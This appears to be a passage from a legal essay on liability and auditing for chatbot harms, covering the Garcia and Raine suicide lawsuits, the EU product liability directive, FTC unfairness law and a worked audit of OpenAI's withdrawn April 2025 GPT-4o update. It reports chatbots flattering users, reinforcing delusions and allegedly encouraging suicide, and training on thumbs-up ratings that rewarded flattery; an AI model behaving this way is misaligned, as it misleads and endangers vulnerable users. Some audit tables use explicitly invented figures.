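Before a court can apply either test to a chatbot, it has to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had become critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. In 2020 another federal appeals court rejected a similar claim about an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. Courts do this partly to protect free speech, since authors might stop writing useful books if they were strictly liable for every mistake.

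*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this for chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In her complaint, she criticized the app for, among other things, failing to check users' ages and making its characters seem human.

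In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. Florida doesn't require plaintiffs to prove a reasonable alternative design, although a jury can consider one. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

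Judge Conway's distinction between design and expression can be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, and a single sentence from a character looks more like expression. But training a model on thumbs-up ratings is a design choice that causes harm through what the model writes. An audit that compares two versions of a model helps a court here because it traces a change in thousands of replies to one decision by the developer, so the argument doesn't depend on whether any particular sentence was acceptable.

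*Raine v. OpenAI* relies more directly on alternatives. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco, claiming that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing ended the conversations, even though the company could block requests for copyrighted text. If the complaint is right, OpenAI already had much of the technology for a safer design.

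In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts for years. The argument about the terms of use seems the weakest. *Barker* covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and a company can surely foresee that some teenagers will try to get around a safeguard. The point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is more serious, because it raises the same question about cause that complicates the research on chatbots and psychosis.

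Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four were about people who had died by suicide, and the other three came from people who said ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or caused a breakdown.

### From a harm rate to one person

These plaintiffs have to prove what happened to one person, whereas an audit measures what happens across thousands of conversations. A simple calculation connects the two. If r₁ is the harm rate with the current design and r₂ is the lower rate with the alternative, the chance that the alternative would have prevented a given harmful reply is:

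1 − r₂ / r₁

In the invented filter example, the loose filter cut harmful replies from 30 to 18, so it would have had a 40% chance of preventing any given one. The strict filter with a second check cut them to 13, so its chance would have been 57%. To meet the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, the alternative has to cut the harm rate by more than half, so the loose filter would not be enough. The calculation assumes that the plaintiff's conversation was typical and that the alternative never makes a harmless reply harmful.

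A plaintiff who has the transcript could offer better evidence by having an expert give each design the conversation up to the harmful reply, generate the next reply a thousand times, and count how often it is harmful. This works less well for months of conversation than for a single reply, because different earlier replies would have led to different later messages. The plaintiff must still prove that the reply contributed to the injury.

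### The European directive

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, even if people use it over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

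The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. This resembles the rule suggested earlier for audits, under which a refusal counts against the developer only if some outside evidence already points to harm.

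A court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

The presumption that matters most for AI cases applies when proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complicated. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes whichever was too hard to prove. A family might benefit from this if it could show from replayed conversations that an update probably made a chatbot more dangerous, even if no expert could explain what had changed inside the model. The company can rebut any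 of these presumptions.

The directive covers only some of the harms an auditor might measure. It provides compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health, but not for ordinary distress. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner can claim for the lost data, but a business whose accounts it deletes cannot. Flattery and deception count only if they lead to damage the directive covers. The preamble also excludes information from what counts as a product, so European courts may have to draw the same line between design and expression that Judge Conway drew.

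A product isn't defective merely because a better version came out later, so a claimant can't win just by pointing to the next model's lower harm rate. But a substantial modification counts as putting the product on the market again. A chatbot released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules in January 2027 if its performance then changed in an unforeseen way that raised the risk. Companies can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defense. An audit that had already described the defect would make this defense difficult.

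### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC has given up disparate-impact claims but can still act against unfair practices. Under a 1994 amendment, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" to consumers, they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In an enforcement case, the commission has to prove all three conditions, but it doesn't have to find a safer design or show that anyone has already been injured.

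The last condition requires weighing harm against benefit, like the final stage of the rule of reason. The middle condition has no counterpart in the three steps. Developers could argue that users can close the app. That is a poor answer for someone in a crisis or for a child, but it is more convincing for an adult who dislikes flattery and can turn it off in the settings. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Such orders gather information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

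### Law, contract and voluntary audits

| Route | Who starts it | Who must persuade | What follows a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Worker, applicant or government | Challenger on disparity and alternative, employer on business need | Order to change the practice, sometimes back pay |
| Restatement | Injured person | Injured person | Damages |
| *Barker*, second route | Injured person | Injured person on causation, maker on benefits and risks | Damages |
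| EU directive | Injured person | Injured person, with help from presumptions | Compensation |
| FTC unfairness | FTC | FTC | Usually an order to stop |
| Voluntary audit | Developer | Whoever the criteria specify | Usually a report |
| Contractual audit | Customer or investor | Whoever the contract specifies | Whatever the contract provides |

An audit can begin before anyone is hurt and can cover harms too mild to sue over. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its internal tests, but only after an injury, and a settlement may keep the results from the public.

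An audit can also affect a later lawsuit. A report that identifies a feasible alternative gives an injured person much of what the Restatement requires them to prove, and a developer that refused the alternative will have trouble claiming it didn't know. Developers may worry that adopting the alternative would look like an admission, but federal courts generally don't admit a company's later safety improvements as proof that the earlier design was defective. They can admit them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. California's courts don't apply the equivalent protection in strict liability cases, but even there, a developer that fixes the fault should have fewer future injuries to pay for.

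A contract can make the three steps legally binding without new legislation. Suppose a hospital group licenses a model to answer patients' messages. Its contract could name an auditor, set the harm rates and tolerances, and require the developer to supply logs and test a limited number of alternatives. If the audit found a less harmful alternative to a justified feature, the developer would have 60 days to adopt it. If the developer missed that deadline, the hospital group could withhold payment or end the contract.

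Large customers have the bargaining power to insist on such terms, and investors and insurers might too. People using a free chatbot at home do not, and a clause in the hospital's contract will protect them only if the developer makes the same change for everyone.

A voluntary audit can gain a little legal force if the developer makes public promises about it. If a company tells consumers that it adopts every safety change its auditor recommends and then doesn't, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. A careful lawyer may therefore advise the company to promise only to "consider" the recommendations, so the wording of the promise matters to anyone negotiating an audit.

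## One audit from start to finish

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users. This case can test the whole procedure. GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT, but the case is unusually well documented. Nobody applied the three steps at the time, but an auditor could still get quite far with public documents and can say exactly which of OpenAI's records would settle the remaining questions.

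### The update and the version before it

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the April 25 update was meant to improve the model's decisions about what to save in memory and its problem-solving in science and mathematics. The notes also mention subtle changes to make the model "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI released no new benchmark scores, explaining that the improvements were hard to quantify (Neowin, 2025).

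OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports a simpler explanation from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

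The whole update is a fairer choice for the practice than the thumbs-up signal alone, though a challenger would probably prefer to name the signal. If the changes caused the flattery only in combination, removing that signal might not have prevented it, and nobody could be sure without retraining the model. The whole update is also what OpenAI was able to withdraw. The company could narrow the practice by producing the results of its separate tests.

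The audit compares the April update with the previous version of GPT-4o, from March 27. That version is an imperfect baseline because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. An auditor should also test the version dated November 2024. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the April update, but it can show whether flattery had been growing for months.

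Both versions need the same system prompt. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and changed the prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the March version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. Conversations from that Monday therefore show the combined effect of the update and the new prompt.

### What the published figures measure

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update overly flattering and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its second, OpenAI added that the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Neither account gives the share of replies that did any of this, so we can't calculate a harm rate from them. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries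 point out.

Independent researchers later measured GPT-4o, but not the withdrawn April update, which OpenAI had launched only in ChatGPT. They used the API, the connection that software developers use. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced their benchmark, ELEPHANT, which partly uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Among 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, GPT-4o cleared the writer in 36% of cases when it answered freely, but in 52% when it could give only a verdict.

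In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each in October 2025, with another AI model playing a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT window, even though OpenAI describes the two as closely matched. In the ChatGPT window, it showed about three times as much as its successor, GPT-5. The sample is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores). The measure combines how often a behavior occurs with how strong it is, so it isn't a harm rate.

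OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a flattery score of 0.145 on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials on real traffic, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Nobody can convert those percentages into a number of replies without the starting rate. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o of summer 2025, months after the withdrawal.

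The challenger can still make its case on mild flattery without a measured rate. OpenAI admitted that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Suppose the audit requires at least 5 extra cases of excessive praise per 1,000 replies, the illustrative threshold used earlier. At that rate, someone who read 100 replies over the weekend would see half an extra case on average and would hardly notice. Users complained right away, so the increase was almost certainly larger.

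This evidence is indirect, and a few ridiculous screenshots can persuade people who never received such a reply. But OpenAI was monitoring the update that weekend and reached the same conclusion. That seems enough for this step, which only requires the company to explain itself. For more serious behavior, such as urging someone to act on an impulse, OpenAI's admission shows that it happened but not how much more often than before the update.

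### A sample that would have settled it

The auditor can take the basic standard from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also told Fortune (2025) that the behavior went against the company's goals.

The definition still has to distinguish flattery from kindness. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes ELEPHANT for counting warmth toward its flattery score, so a reply can get a better score by being cold. An auditor could instead count replies that endorse a belief or plan that the user's own message gives good reason to doubt. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the updated chatbot replied that the idea had potential. That reply would count, but sympathy for someone whose cafe had just failed would not.

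The main sample would be 10,000 conversations in which people asked for advice, from the week before the release began on April 24. Later conversations would be less suitable because the update may have changed what people wrote. OpenAI would replay the sampled conversations one reply at a time with both versions, using the system prompt from April 25 and each user's saved memories. Graders would not be told which version wrote each reply. If the March version endorsed a bad idea in 5% of replies, this sample would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 1.1 percentage points at the 1% significance level.

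The update also changed when ChatGPT saved memories, and OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. Replaying single replies can't measure that effect if both versions get the same memories. OpenAI's trial before the release could have, because different users had different versions over a period of time. OpenAI compared the groups' ratings and usage, and it could also have graded those users' conversations for flattery. The auditor would count users instead of conversations.

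A third test would cover disputes between people, where it is hard to know who is right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. A model that assures both writers they did nothing wrong is probably flattering at least one of them. The auditor should run this test in the ChatGPT window, because people used the update there.

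Auditing rarer and more serious behavior requires a separate, larger sample of people in distress. OpenAI would have had to build a way to find them, because in spring 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### What the user ratings can justify

Unlike many employers in the hiring cases, OpenAI had evidence for the update before releasing it. The update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of questions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the user trial preferred its answers to those of the other candidate versions and were more likely to come back daily.

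Daily return only measures engagement. The preference for the update's answers is more relevant, but flattery could have produced it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

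An update that only flattered people could therefore have won OpenAI's trial. To show a benefit, the company needs a measure that flattery can't improve, such as the share of science and coding questions the model answers correctly. It named better problem-solving as a purpose, so it may well have such results, but it has not published them. To show a benefit for memory, it could show that people had to repeat themselves less often.

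Even good results on science questions would not justify every change in the update. If the better answers came from fresher data, they would not justify training on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's separate tests of each change might show which one helped.

According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged flattery, though some expert testers found the update slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. An auditor should ask for those messages. They can show whether OpenAI knew about the flattery when it decided that the users' ratings mattered more, though not whether the update helped anyone.

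On the published evidence, OpenAI has not justified the update. A tester's feeling that something is off is weak evidence by itself, and a company that withdrew every update a tester disliked would release few updates. But OpenAI bears the burden of persuasion at this step, and the testers had noticed something its measurements were not designed to detect.

### Going back a version

That finding would end the audit. If OpenAI instead produced convincing science results, the challenger would have to propose a less harmful design, and the March version is the obvious candidate. The rollback shows that version was feasible.

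The March version was also flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose not to go back any further because that version had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The April update was live for only about four days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. The rollback made the March version the default again, and an auditor who approved it without measuring that version could have missed much of the harm.

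OpenAI's choice does give some indication of how much usefulness it was willing to lose. It gave up whatever the April update had gained within three days, so it would have trouble arguing that those gains were indispensable. (It was acting in a hurry and under public ridicule, and may have expected to recover them soon.)

The new system prompt is another possible alternative. OpenAI says it was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gives no measurement of its effect. The *GPT-5 System Card* warns that prompts have less effect than further training.

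The challenger's best alternative may be a version that OpenAI tested but didn't release. Engineers made many candidates for the April update, chose the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, tried those on users, and released the winner. The other finalists had passed the same intelligence and safety tests, so OpenAI could have released one of them with little extra work. One may have lost partly because it flattered people less.

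### How the missing numbers could change the finding

The figures in the next two tables are invented. Suppose OpenAI tests each version by replaying 10,000 advice conversations and asking 50,000 science and coding questions with known answers.

| Version | Replies endorsing a bad idea | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 500 | 70.0% |
| April update | 800 | 72.0% |
| A losing finalist | 550 | 71.6% |

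The criteria for excessive praise are again illustrative. The update's benefit must be at least 1 percentage point. An alternative must remove at least half the added harm and lose at most 1 point of usefulness.

With these figures, the April update passes the second step but fails the third, because the finalist removes 250 of the 300 extra endorsements and loses only 0.4 points of accuracy, or just under 1 point at the unfavorable end of the 95% interval. The March version removes all 300 but loses 2 points, so it would not qualify, even though OpenAI chose it.

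| Change to one invented figure | Finding |
|---|---|
| The April update endorses 550 bad ideas, not 800 | Too little evidence, because chance could explain 50 more |
| The April update answers 70.5% correctly, not 72% | No adequate justification, so the search for alternatives is unnecessary |
| The finalist endorses 700 bad ideas, not 550 | OpenAI may keep the update, because the finalist removes only a third of the added harm |

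In the last case, OpenAI could keep an update that endorses bad ideas 60% more often than the previous version. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had asked it for advice once that weekend, about 150,000 more people would have received such an endorsement. The criteria for excessive praise have no final step that weighs harm against benefit, which is defensible for overpraising a poem but not for encouraging a rash decision. The auditor therefore needs to sort the endorsements by severity before applying any thresholds.

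### What has happened since

Only OpenAI could now run this audit, which compares the March and April versions of GPT-4o, and only if it kept both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The company never released a dated copy of the 2025 versions, and the latest one available is from November 2024.

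After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to add a test for flattery. The *GPT-5 System Card* reported results from such a test three months later. OpenAI had also used a flattery score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both scores, the test would be partly circular, like Chicago's test for paramedics. The measurements from real traffic are a useful check on this, even though the starting rate is missing.

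In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In October 2025, it created further test sets when it updated GPT-5's handling of people in distress.

OpenAI has been less consistent about keeping another promise, to explain the known limitations of even small updates. Its release notes explain the known limitations of a June 2025 change to ChatGPT's voice, but list only improvements for two updates to its everyday chat models in February and March 2026.

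Outsiders also can't tell whether a bad flattery score would stop a release that users liked. The company is still under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and one of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### The completed audit

| Step | Evidence available | Evidence missing | Provisional finding |
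|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and comparator | Release dates, the main changes in the update, and the date of the new system prompt | Separate tests of each change, and copies of both versions | The practice is the whole April update, and the comparator is the March version with the same system prompt |
| 1. Harm | OpenAI's admission, users' complaints, and later tests of other GPT-4o versions | A harm rate for either version, especially for people in distress | Prima facie case for mild flattery, but too little evidence on graver behavior |
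| 2. Justification | Favorable user ratings, more frequent return, and testers' misgivings | Results for science, coding and memory, and the staff's messages about flattery | Not justified, because flattery alone could explain the ratings |
| 3. Alternative, if OpenAI proved a benefit | A rollback that took about a day, a quick prompt change, and several losing finalists | Flattery and usefulness of each alternative | The March version was feasible but also flattering, and a losing finalist might have been better |
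| Verdict | OpenAI's withdrawal of the update and its statement that the release was "the wrong call" | Any measurement of what happened to users | More harm without an adequate justification, so OpenAI was right to withdraw the update but should also have tested the March version |
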